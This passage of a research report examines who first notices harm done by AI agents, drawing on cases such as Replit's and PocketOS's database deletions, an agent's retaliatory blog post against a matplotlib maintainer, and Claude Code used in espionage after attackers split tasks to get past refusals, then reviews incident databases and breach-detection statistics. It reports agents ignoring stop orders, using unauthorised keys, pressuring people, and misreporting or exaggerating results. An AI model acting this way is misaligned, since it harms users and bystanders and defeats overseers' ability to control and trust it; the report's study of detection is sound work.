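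These numbers are too small to support a percentage, and the cases are not independent. Five of the seven incidents came from Irregular's tests, as did Meta's. Insiders were the first to notice four incidents, all from those tests, and these surfaced because of Anthropic's search or, probably, because Anthropic had alerted Irregular. Without that search, there would be little to count beyond the two cases in which outsiders publicly raised the alarm.

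Counting victims instead of incidents would increase the share of detections credited to insiders. The Hugging Face intrusion counts as one incident, but OpenAI also found four accounts on other services that its agents had entered during the same episode.

The table is also probably incomplete. Järviniemi and colleagues list two further notices that OpenAI published in September, about incidents involving DSEwiki and RubyGems, and a report by the research organisation Transluce of early rogue agent activity on the website urlquery.net. Every agent in the table was being tested, so the share of incidents that outsiders noticed first could be quite different for agents doing ordinary work.

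## Who notices when agents in everyday use cause harm?

When an agent does ordinary work, usually no evaluator reads its transcripts afterwards, and the people who run it may not be watching. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who notices instead. In three of them, the person whose data or reputation the agent had damaged noticed and complained in public. In the fourth, an espionage campaign, the developer noticed, and it is unclear whether any of the victims had.

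### Customers and users

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language and the agent wrote the code. Lemkin called it an experiment, but it was ordinary use of a commercial product with live data.

By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the database after nine days, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. Lemkin had told it to stop making changes, including eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent responded with destructive commands. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, so nothing kept those commands from reaching the live data.

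How Lemkin found out is less clear. SaaStr writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but Fortune (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying it "told me it deleted the database". The agent probably admitted the deletion once he started asking questions. It also told him he could not get the data back, but he later recovered it himself. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so it may have been guessing. A user who relies on the agent to report the damage can notice the harm quickly but badly misjudge its size.

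Jason Lemkin wrote on X on July 18 that he would never trust Replit again. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began a public reply, reproduced by NDTV, with "We saw Jason's post". This suggests that Replit learned of the deletion from its customer, though it doesn't rule out an earlier internal alert. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI incidents shared on social media, also cites this case as an example of an incident that surfaced first on X.

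Whether an outsider noticed first depends on who counts as the operator. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists Replit as both developer and deployer, and lists Lemkin and the users of his database among those harmed. By that classification Lemkin is an outsider, but he also set the agent's task, as an operator does, so he could equally be called the operator. Counts of who noticed first will vary with how people like him are classified.

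The roles are clearer in the case of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. PocketOS was the operator of a coding agent that deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

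The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it found a login credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access key to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses, without realising that Railway's keys allowed every action, including deletion. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

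When asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the trial copy. That may be right, but a model's later explanation may not match the actual reason it acted.

Crane noticed the problem without needing a monitoring system. Within ten minutes of the deletion, he had written publicly to Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

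On Saturday morning drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses, who were his customers, rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The businesses were the external parties in this case, and they would have noticed the missing bookings on Saturday even if Crane had told them nothing. But by then drivers were already waiting, and the businesses had no way of knowing that an AI agent was the cause.

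Crane also lists earlier complaints from Cursor users, including one who asked it to find duplicate articles and watched it delete their dissertation and operating system. These accounts are secondhand, so they are weaker evidence than his own, but they suggest that users often discover this kind of damage by watching it happen.

### People with no connection to the agent

In February 2026, an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun offered a small change to speed up matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who had never dealt with the agent before, turned the change down because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

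The agent was apparently trying to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code, which could work only if he read the post, so he did not have to detect anything. An agent that threatens or pressures someone will usually have to reveal itself to that person.

Shambaugh also already knew that the post's author was an agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he had been experimenting with similar tools, so he did not mistake the 1,100-word post for the work of an obsessive person who might hurt him. He spent hours that day writing a public reply. Most people would be less prepared. For example, the student who caught the UK institute's agent during its test thought he was arguing with a human.

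Bystanders could see the post too, but many of them did not recognise it as harmful. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh came across took the agent's side, generally when people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and attributed quotes to him that he had never written. It later admitted that a reporter had used AI that made them up. This was careless use of a tool, not necessarily an agent, but the person misquoted again caught the error, because he knew what he had written and a reader would have had to check.

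Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent. He asked publicly for help, and a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack about eight hours in. No person works such hours, so this is good evidence that the agent was running by itself. Shambaugh accepts that it doesn't show whether somebody had told the agent beforehand to retaliate against people who rejected its code.

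The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The agent ran on OpenClaw, new software that lets agents act freely on the internet with their own accounts. In messages that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before it appeared. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first.

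These are an anonymous person's claims about their own conduct, but even if they are all true, they reflect poorly on the operator. The operator had told the agent to keep a blog so that its activity would be easy to follow. The attack appeared on that blog, and the agent kept running for six more days. Either the operator was not reading the blog, or they read it and let the agent continue. An affected party who assumes the operator already knows may be wrong, and even an operator who does know may not step in.

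### Platforms

Railway carried out the PocketOS deletion but learned of it from its customer. The command came with a valid key, so Railway had no obvious reason to treat it as a mistake. According to Railway's later explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, a customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, and it eventually recovered PocketOS's data. The delay gives customers time to notice a bad deletion, but it doesn't help Railway detect one itself.

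GitHub hosted both the proposed code change and the blog that attacked Shambaugh, and the agent was still offering code to other projects the following week. GitHub suspended an agent's account during the UK institute's test, but that agent had been planting malicious files, which security software can look for. An unfair blog post has no similar technical sign, and a platform that tried to judge every quarrel between its users would get many wrong.

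Matplotlib's own volunteers did spot someone else's agent early. Like a small platform, the project accepts code from strangers and has rules about who may contribute. Shambaugh recognised that the account was automated and rejected its code before it had harmed anyone, although the rejection also provoked the attack. According to Willison, the code was clearly AI-generated and the account's profile featured crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a running joke among OpenClaw users. An operator who wanted to hide an agent would leave out such emoji.

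Platforms are probably good at noticing agents that break rules the platforms already enforce, but they are much less likely to notice harm that an agent does by using a valid key or writing ordinary prose.

### Developers

Anthropic was the first known party to notice an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

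A person chose each target. Claude then scanned the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In Anthropic's example, this took one to four hours, and the person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

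Claude would normally refuse to help with a cyberattack, so the attackers posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences and split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic detected them in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long. A company that saw only one scan or one password attempt would have had much less evidence of an attack.

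Anthropic was not especially fast to detect the campaign, taking up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack activity, according to Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. It then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them, so some accounts could have been in use for more than three weeks. The two-week figure comes from Lee because the printed record of Anthropic's testimony to Congress garbles the sentence about timing.

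The logs also needed checking, because Claude often exaggerated its successes to the attackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". A developer that relied on its model's account of the damage could alarm organisations that had lost nothing. The organisations themselves can best confirm whether a stolen password worked.

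### Had the espionage targets noticed?

Anthropic does not say how many of the roughly 30 targets had noticed anything before it contacted them.

Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations. That would make little sense if the victims had already shut them out, so at least some victims had probably not noticed the intrusion, or had noticed only part of it. In one case the attackers also had Claude create a hidden user account so that they could return.

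On the other hand, the attack was noisy. At its peak Claude made several requests a second, and its scans reached the targets' own systems. A target could well have noticed the scans, though perhaps without giving them much thought, since internet-facing systems are scanned all the time. Lee argues that the targets' security staff could not see the opening stages because these took place inside Anthropic's service, but this is true of writing the attack code and not of the scans.

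Most of the break-ins failed, according to Anthropic's testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), but that doesn't mean anyone detected them. An attack can fail because a defender spots it or because existing security measures block it, and in the second case nobody may ever notice the attempt.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Anthropic declined to name the targets, as CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports. Its public report also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises this omission because a victim that Anthropic had missed could not use the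 report to discover the attack. Anthropic told Congress that it had shared such indicators with its partners, but this does not help other companies. It also notified affected organisations only "as appropriate", so some targets of failed attempts may never have heard from it.

### The type of harm and who notices it

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | First to notice | What gave it away | Who else could have noticed |
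|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The customer | Probably the agent's answers to his questions | Replit |
| PocketOS | The operator | The live data disappeared | The rental businesses, by the next morning |
| Shambaugh | The affected party | The agent sent him the link | The operator, by reading the blog |
| Claude Code espionage | The developer, as far as anyone has said | Sustained activity | The targets, from scans and break-ins |

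They suggest that when an agent does sudden and obvious damage to one party, that party reports it, but that when someone uses an agent quietly against many victims, each victim sees a small part of the harm and only the developer's logs show all of it.

Harm in the first kind of case is harder for the developer to notice. Whichever company hosted Claude for Cursor received the text of the command that deleted PocketOS's data, but coding agents routinely delete things at their users' request. The command would have looked the same if Crane had wanted the deletion, so only someone who knew what PocketOS needed could tell that it was a disaster.

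But the number of victims affects detection less than the pattern implies. The PocketOS deletion affected rental businesses across the country, and all of them could see that their bookings were missing. The espionage campaign was hard to see mainly because the attackers tried to hide it and because copying data leaves the original in place. A single organisation attacked in the same way might have noticed no more than the thirty organisations did.

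A case from the tests fits the pattern even less well. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records from a real company's database, and the company apparently did not notice, even though the damage was sudden and fell on a single party, as it did with Lemkin and Crane. Perhaps nobody there needed the records before Anthropic got in touch. Lemkin and Crane, by contrast, were using their agents when the data disappeared, and Crane's customers needed their data the next morning.

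A better rule is that victims notice when an agent interrupts something they are doing or forces itself on their attention. This rule also covers less dramatic damage. According to NDTV, Lemkin accused Replit's agent of deleting the database and of covering up faults with invented data and false reports. Anyone who opens an empty database can see that something is wrong, but false entries in a working one could go unnoticed for a long time, even though the harm falls on one customer who uses it every day.

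Developers won't always be able to detect these harms from their logs. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between models from several companies, so that none of them saw everything the agent did. Chocron and colleagues mention an attacker who used Claude Code together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Anthropic caught the spies because they did so much of their work through Claude for so long. If they had divided that work among four or five developers' models, each developer might have seen only a few harmless-looking technical tasks.

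## What can AI incident databases say about who noticed first?

The intrusions at Hugging Face and PocketOS are well known because people wrote about them at length, but a dozen such cases are too few to show how often outsiders notice first. Public databases hold thousands more, but the three best known do not appear to have a field for who discovered an incident. The way they collect entries also probably exaggerates the share that outsiders discover.

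### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors come across a news article about an incident and submit it. Human editors then decide whether it qualifies and group reports about the same event under one title.

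The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is mostly automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. AIM is therefore much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time of the same count. Many of its entries overlap, because articles about one event can be recorded as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

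AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a collection that its editors assemble by hand from public sources.

None of the three databases appears to record who discovered the harm. The AI Incident Database names many people who submitted reports, but they may not have discovered the harm themselves. Its optional classification schemes cover matters such as the sector, the system's goal and the technical failure (AI Incident Database, *List of taxonomies*). AIM labels the industry, the type of harm, the affected group and the system's task. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists AIAAIC's main headings as risk, harm, sector, system and governance.

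Kumar and colleagues' own registry comes closer to recording who noticed first. It sorts 487 records of events involving AI agents by how they surfaced: as a real-world attack or attempted attack, a failure with no attacker, a weakness that someone reported to the vendor, or a researcher's demonstration. But these categories don't show who noticed first, since a victim, a platform or a developer could have been the first to notice a real attack.

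The registry's contents also depend heavily on the choice of sources. Reported weaknesses and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those 285 involved actual harm. A single security website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis. A count of discoverers in this registry would include many security researchers, mainly because they publish their findings. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the shares they report as rates for agents in general.

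### What has to happen before a harm becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. They call the second stage attribution, although it requires only recognising that AI was involved, not identifying whose agent it was.

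Losses compound across the stages. If 80% of harms passed each stage, only 26% would pass all six. The losses also differ between kinds of harm, which distorts any count of who noticed first.

The table shows this with invented percentages. Suppose agents cause 2,000 harms. Outsiders can see half of them, such as a crashed checkout. The other half leave traces only in the developer's or operator's logs, such as a login with a stolen password that changes nothing. For simplicity, the first stage here means that somebody detects the harm.

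| Stage | Visible to outsiders: share passing | Left of 1,000 | Visible only in logs: share passing | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | 80% | 800 | 40% | 400 |
| Someone recognises an AI failure | 50% | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| A record survives | 90% | 360 | 90% | 324 |
| Someone reports it | 50% | 180 | 5% | 16 |
| The database picks up the report | 60% | 108 | 60% | 10 |
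| The report fits the scope | 90% | 97 | 90% | 9 |

In this hypothetical example, outsiders noticed 800 of the 1,200 detected harms, or 67%, but the harms they noticed make up 97 of the 106 database entries, or about 92%. Almost all of this distortion comes from the reporting stage, because companies in the example seldom publicise harm they find in their own logs.

That assumption is realistic for most companies. A victim often wants publicity, as Jer Crane did when PocketOS lost its data, and can give a journalist screenshots and an angry quote. A company that catches its agent misbehaving and quietly fixes the problem gives journalists nothing to write about. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking victims and to miss slow harm spread over many people.

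A database could also understate the outsiders' role. In the example, outsiders lose half of their cases at the second stage because they don't realise that AI was involved. The student who caught the UK institute's agent would not have realised it either if the institute had not contacted him. If companies published their own discoveries as often as outsiders do, the last column would end at 87 and the outsiders' share would fall to 53%, below the true 67%. Large AI developers published several such discoveries in 2026, so a database could understate the outsiders' role in incidents involving those companies while overstating it elsewhere. Researchers cannot correct for this without the real percentages, which nobody has measured.

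### Collecting cases from public posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for cases on X instead of in the news. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

The initial collection contained about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or shock. Each post had to include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the rest, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 posts scored at least 5, and they described 698 separate incidents once duplicates were removed.

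Two people rated 52 posts by hand to check the scoring. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is decent for a difficult judgement, but it only shows that the model read posts much as people did, and a convincing fake screenshot could fool both. Most of the incidents (516 of 698) also received the lowest qualifying score.

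Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or more attention to them could explain part of the increase.

The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these cases, which is good evidence that databases built on news miss a lot of harm that somebody has already noticed and described in public. This finding is weaker evidence about who notices first, because the method largely determines the answer. Cases were usually documented with a transcript, which the person using the agent normally has but an affected outsider, such as the owner of a crashed website, does not.

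Many of these users, such as Jason Lemkin in the Replit case, could also be called operators. Outsiders discovered nearly everything in the collection if users count as outsiders, but very little if users count as operators. The highest-scoring incident, the attack on Scott Shambaugh, is an exception because he had nothing to do with the agent.

Even people who talk to an AI system every day can take a long time to notice that it is deceiving them. One user asked an agent to start Claude Opus, but the agent failed and pretended to be Opus for seven hours before confessing. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

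### Missing dates, names and channels

To establish who noticed first, a researcher needs to know when things happened and who was involved, but database entries often lack this information. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents. Only 4,276 had a recorded date for when the harm began. For the others, the best available date was the one under which a database had listed the incident. Of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, 1,706 named no company that had provided or deployed the AI system. Without that name, a coder may be unable to tell whether the person who discovered the harm was an insider.

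Of the 1,901 incidents their study examined in detail, companies reported 33, or 1.7%, in filings to the US financial regulator. This figure does not measure how often companies noticed an incident first, because companies may have discovered many of the others themselves and decided that investors did not need to know.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm to children, covers 1,331 incidents from the same three databases. The reports on 112 of them lacked enough detail to identify the kind of harm the child had suffered. Every incident reached the databases through a third party such as a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none included the child's own account. A child or parent presumably noticed the harm first in many of these cases, but the databases show only who spoke about it publicly.

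Jiao and colleagues did not code the reporting channel, the route by which an incident became known, and they recommend that future work do so. This would be useful, but it would not establish who noticed first, because a parent may have noticed a harm a year before a lawsuit made it public.

Companies hold more detailed records than incident databases do. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases depend on public information and so usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. The alerts and internal messages that would show when an employee first noticed a problem are probably just as hard to obtain.

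### Two attempts to measure discovery

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) classifies 480 incidents by who detected them. It reports that internal monitoring detected 24 (5%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings identified the other 456.

The 95% figure fairly describes how known incidents became public, but it probably overstates how often outsiders notice first. Public records leave out many problems that companies find and fix themselves. Journalists and courts also tend to publicise harm that someone else, possibly a company employee, has already noticed. The two groups add up to exactly 480, so the study treated no case as unclear, although news reports often don't say who noticed. If its coders assumed outside discovery when reports didn't mention internal monitoring, that would have raised the figure further.

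The study also found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents met the EU's monitoring rules at least partly, against 5.3% of the others. This is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it seems, because the rules require companies to monitor their products after release, and a company that caught a problem this way had already done much of what they require. The study cautions that 24 incidents is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

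*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) found that 53% of 36 public AI failures were "silent", meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a user complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. This category mixes insiders with outsiders, since a company's own staff may carry out an audit while a complaint usually comes from a customer, so the figure doesn't show how often outsiders noticed first. The sample is small, but the result suggests that automatic alerts miss many failures.

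### How to code who noticed first

A researcher could do better with existing entries by using each one as a pointer to other sources. After drawing a random sample and removing duplicates, the researcher would look for the earliest sign that somebody had noticed the harmful activity in each entry, and choose one of the codes below.

| Code | Who noticed first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | The person or organisation harmed | Shambaugh, reading the agent's post |
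| Bystander | Someone else who came across the activity | The student who spotted malware on GitHub |
| Platform | A service the agent used or passed through | PyPI, removing a package |
| Authority | Police or a regulator | A regulator's own inspection |
| Operator | Whoever ran the agent | Crane at PocketOS |
| Developer or evaluator | Whoever trained or tested the model | Anthropic, finding the espionage campaign |
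| Unclear | The sources do not settle it | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

A journalist should count as the discoverer only if they found the harm themselves, and the date of an announcement should not count as the date of discovery. The researcher should label people like Lemkin separately, so that the totals can be reported with them counted either way. If several victims found out in different ways, each should have a separate row. Tests should also have their own label, because developers keep unusually good records of them.

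The most important rule is to classify an entry as unclear if it doesn't record who noticed first. The researcher can then report a range by counting all the unclear cases first as inside discoveries and then as outside ones. Kumar and colleagues did something similar for records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. The share of agent-caused events with real harm ranged from 27% to 42%, depending on how they assigned those records. The range for discovery source might well be wider, but reporting it would be more honest than giving a single figure.

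Coders should also read the original accounts, since headlines can get much more basic facts wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline saying an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. AI models in that project compared each record with a primary source, corrected 76 records, and found two that the source contradicted.

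Two people should code the sample without seeing each other's answers. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators independently apply one of its optional classification schemes, and others then review their work. Kumar and colleagues rightly reported no agreement figure, because their second reviewer could see the first person's labels.

Simple percentage agreement would be misleading here, because almost every entry may receive the same label. Suppose each coder marks 5 of 100 entries as inside discoveries, and they choose the same entry three times. They agree on 96 entries, which sounds excellent. But two people who labelled entries at random in these proportions would agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

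κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

Jiao and colleagues obtained the same value for one of their judgements, whether a report described only a plausible worst case, and treated the result as only indicative. Deciding who noticed first is likely to be at least as hard, so coders should practise on a small batch and settle their disagreements before starting the full sample.

### Two real entries

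The OECD AIM entry *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* describes the July 2026 intrusion. It lists businesses as the affected group and the harm as economic and reputational, but its summary does not mention who noticed the intrusion, so the entry alone leaves that unclear.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so Hugging Face is coded as "affected party." A coder who relied on the ambiguous wording of OpenAI's first announcement might have chosen "developer." The Modal customer needs a separate row. Modal confirmed that the agent had got into the customer's account but not who noticed first, so that row remains unclear.

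The second entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers the break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July. It lists the AI system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", which appears to be a mistake by AIM's software, since the models were attacking. This label could mislead a researcher who searched the database for "detection".

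Anthropic's account supports coding the first to notice as "developer" for all three organisations, though less firmly for the one Anthropic had not yet reached. The account also describes the malicious package that PyPI removed, which needs a fourth row coded "platform". The OECD's summary does not mention PyPI, so a coder relying on it would miss the only outside discovery in the case.

The two entries therefore produce six rows, all from tests. Outsiders noticed first in two of them, or three if the Modal customer or another outsider discovered that break-in.

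## How often do outsiders notice first in computer security?

Security companies have recorded for more than a decade how victims learn of break-ins. The longest series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate intrusions. The share of Mandiant's cases in which the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider fell from 94% in 2011 to 48% in 2025.

### Mandiant's cases since 2011

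Mandiant calls detection internal when an organisation discovers an intrusion itself, for instance through a security alert or an employee who notices something odd. All other detection is external, including warnings from police, security companies and business partners, and messages from the attackers, usually ransom notes.

The table uses figures from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Dwell time is the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its detection, and each figure is a median. A dash marks a figure that Mandiant does not give.

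| Year of the cases | External detection | Internal detection | Dwell time, all cases | Dwell time, internal | Dwell time, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 94% | 6% | 416 | – | – |
| 2015 | 53% | 47% | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2017 | 38% | 62% | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2020 | 41% | 59% | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2022 | 63% | 37% | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2024 | 57% | 43% | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 48% | 52% | 14 | 9 | 25 |

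Trustwave, another security company, found much the same as Mandiant among quite different victims. Food and beverage businesses made up 44% of the breaches it investigated in 2011, and in 84% of its cases a regulator, the police or the public told the victim, according to IAPP's *Breach study little self detection third parties pose risks* (2012). Mandiant's *M-Trends* for that period dealt with "advanced" attackers, whose favourite targets included communications and defence companies. Spies try hard to stay hidden, so the 94% alone could have reflected the kind of clients Mandiant had in its early years.

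In Trustwave's cases, attackers had been inside for an average of 173.5 days when an outsider raised the alarm, compared with 43 days when the victim noticed. Mandiant's figures show the same pattern in most years. Victims with good monitoring tend to catch intruders early, so outsiders mostly find the intrusions that victims have already missed. The gap therefore doesn't show that outsiders are slow to notice intrusions.

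By 2024 the gap had almost disappeared, but only because Mandiant counts attackers as an external source. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) separates attackers from other outside parties. Police, security companies and other outside parties took a median of 26 days to warn the victim, while attackers took five because extortionists want their money quickly. Attackers announced 14% of that year's intrusions, other outside parties reported 43%, and victims found the other 43% themselves.

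Mandiant describes the change in external dwell time from 11 days to 25 as a significant increase, but the detailed figures barely changed. In 2025, dwell time was 26 days, as before, when outside parties reported the intrusion, and seven days when the attackers revealed it themselves. The attackers' share of cases stayed at 14%. The 25-day figure may exclude cases revealed by attackers, while the 11-day figure includes them. Whether or not that explains the change, it is weak evidence that outsiders have become slower.

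### Why the share went up and down

Better detection explains much of the early fall in the share of intrusions that outsiders noticed first. Victims found 6% of intrusions themselves in 2011 and 59% in 2020, while the median dwell time dropped from more than a year to 24 days. All About Security's *Global median dwell time drops below one month* reports that Mandiant credited improvements in how organisations detect intruders. In 2020, organisations in the Americas detected 61% of their intrusions and those in the Asia-Pacific region 52%, according to CISO MAG, so a change in where Mandiant's clients are could also shift the total, even if no organisation's detection changed.

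The share of intrusions that outsiders noticed first then rose from 41% to 63% in two years. ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) describes a general increase in the number of organisations alerted by an outside party in 2022. Yet dwell time kept falling, from 24 days to 16. The external share can be high even if victims haven't become careless, because if police and security companies send more warnings sooner, they will reach some victims who would have found the intruder themselves a week later.

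In 2013, US federal agents told more than 3,000 American companies that hackers had got into their systems, *The Washington Post* reported the following year. Investigators who take over an attacker's server may find files from dozens of victims, none of whom could have seen what was on that server from their own networks.

In extortion cases, victims often learn of the attack from the attackers. The short executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives separate figures for ransomware, in which attackers typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Attackers told the victim in 44% of these cases, the victim noticed first in 41%, and other outsiders gave the first warning in 15%. Some gangs skip the encryption and threaten to publish stolen data. In September 2025, for example, a group sent extortion emails to organisations that used Oracle's business software.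 Mandiant found that the attackers had been getting into these systems since August. Some of those victims might not have noticed the intrusion without the emails.

The latest fall, from 57% to 48%, came entirely from fewer warnings by outside parties, which dropped from 43% of cases to 34%. Excluding intrusions that the attackers announced, outside parties gave the first warning in half of cases in 2024 and 40% in 2025. That is probably the better comparison for harm by AI agents, which seldom have a reason to demand a ransom. Some agents have done something roughly similar, though, by telling the people they harmed. Replit's agent apparently admitted to Jason Lemkin that it had deleted his database, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh sent him a link to the attack.

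The typical intrusion went unnoticed for slightly longer in 2025 than the year before. Mandiant attributes this mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. A remote worker with a real company account does little that would trigger a security alert, and an AI agent using a valid password is hard to detect for the same reason.

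### IBM and Verizon count different things

Mandiant's figures probably overstate how often outsiders notice first, because they cover only organisations that called Mandiant in. A company whose own staff catch an intruder quickly may never need outside investigators, while one that learns of the intrusion from the police very likely does. Nobody can calculate the size of this bias from the published figures.

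IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report is based on direct contact with breached organisations. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts the study for IBM, and the 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). In the 2024 edition, the victims' own security teams and tools had identified 42% of the breaches, up from 33% a year earlier. Third parties other than the attackers, such as the police, had identified 34%, and the attackers themselves had disclosed the other 24%. The 42% is close to Mandiant's 46% for 2023, which is reassuring because the two companies find their cases very differently.

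IBM's and Mandiant's figures for time are not directly comparable. Organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), while Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days. IBM's figure includes containment time, which Mandiant's does not, and a few breaches that last for years raise an average far more than a median. IBM also found that internal teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers. These providers are presumably companies hired to do the work, so the comparison is weak evidence about warnings from unrelated outsiders.

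Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) pools records from many contributors. In the discovery section of the *2025 DBIR*, disclosure by the attacker accounts for 96% of all recorded discovery methods. The contents page of the *2026 DBIR* lists no section on discovery.

Verizon attributes this to how it collects cases. Ransomware gangs publish their victims' names on their own websites, and those posts are now one of the best sources of data on ransomware. When a breach enters the dataset through such a post, Verizon records it as disclosed by the attacker. In many of these cases the victim must have known already, because gangs often name a victim only after it has refused to pay. The 96% therefore reflects how Verizon learned of the breaches and is nearly useless as a measure of who noticed them first. AI incident databases have the same weakness when they rely on news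 stories.

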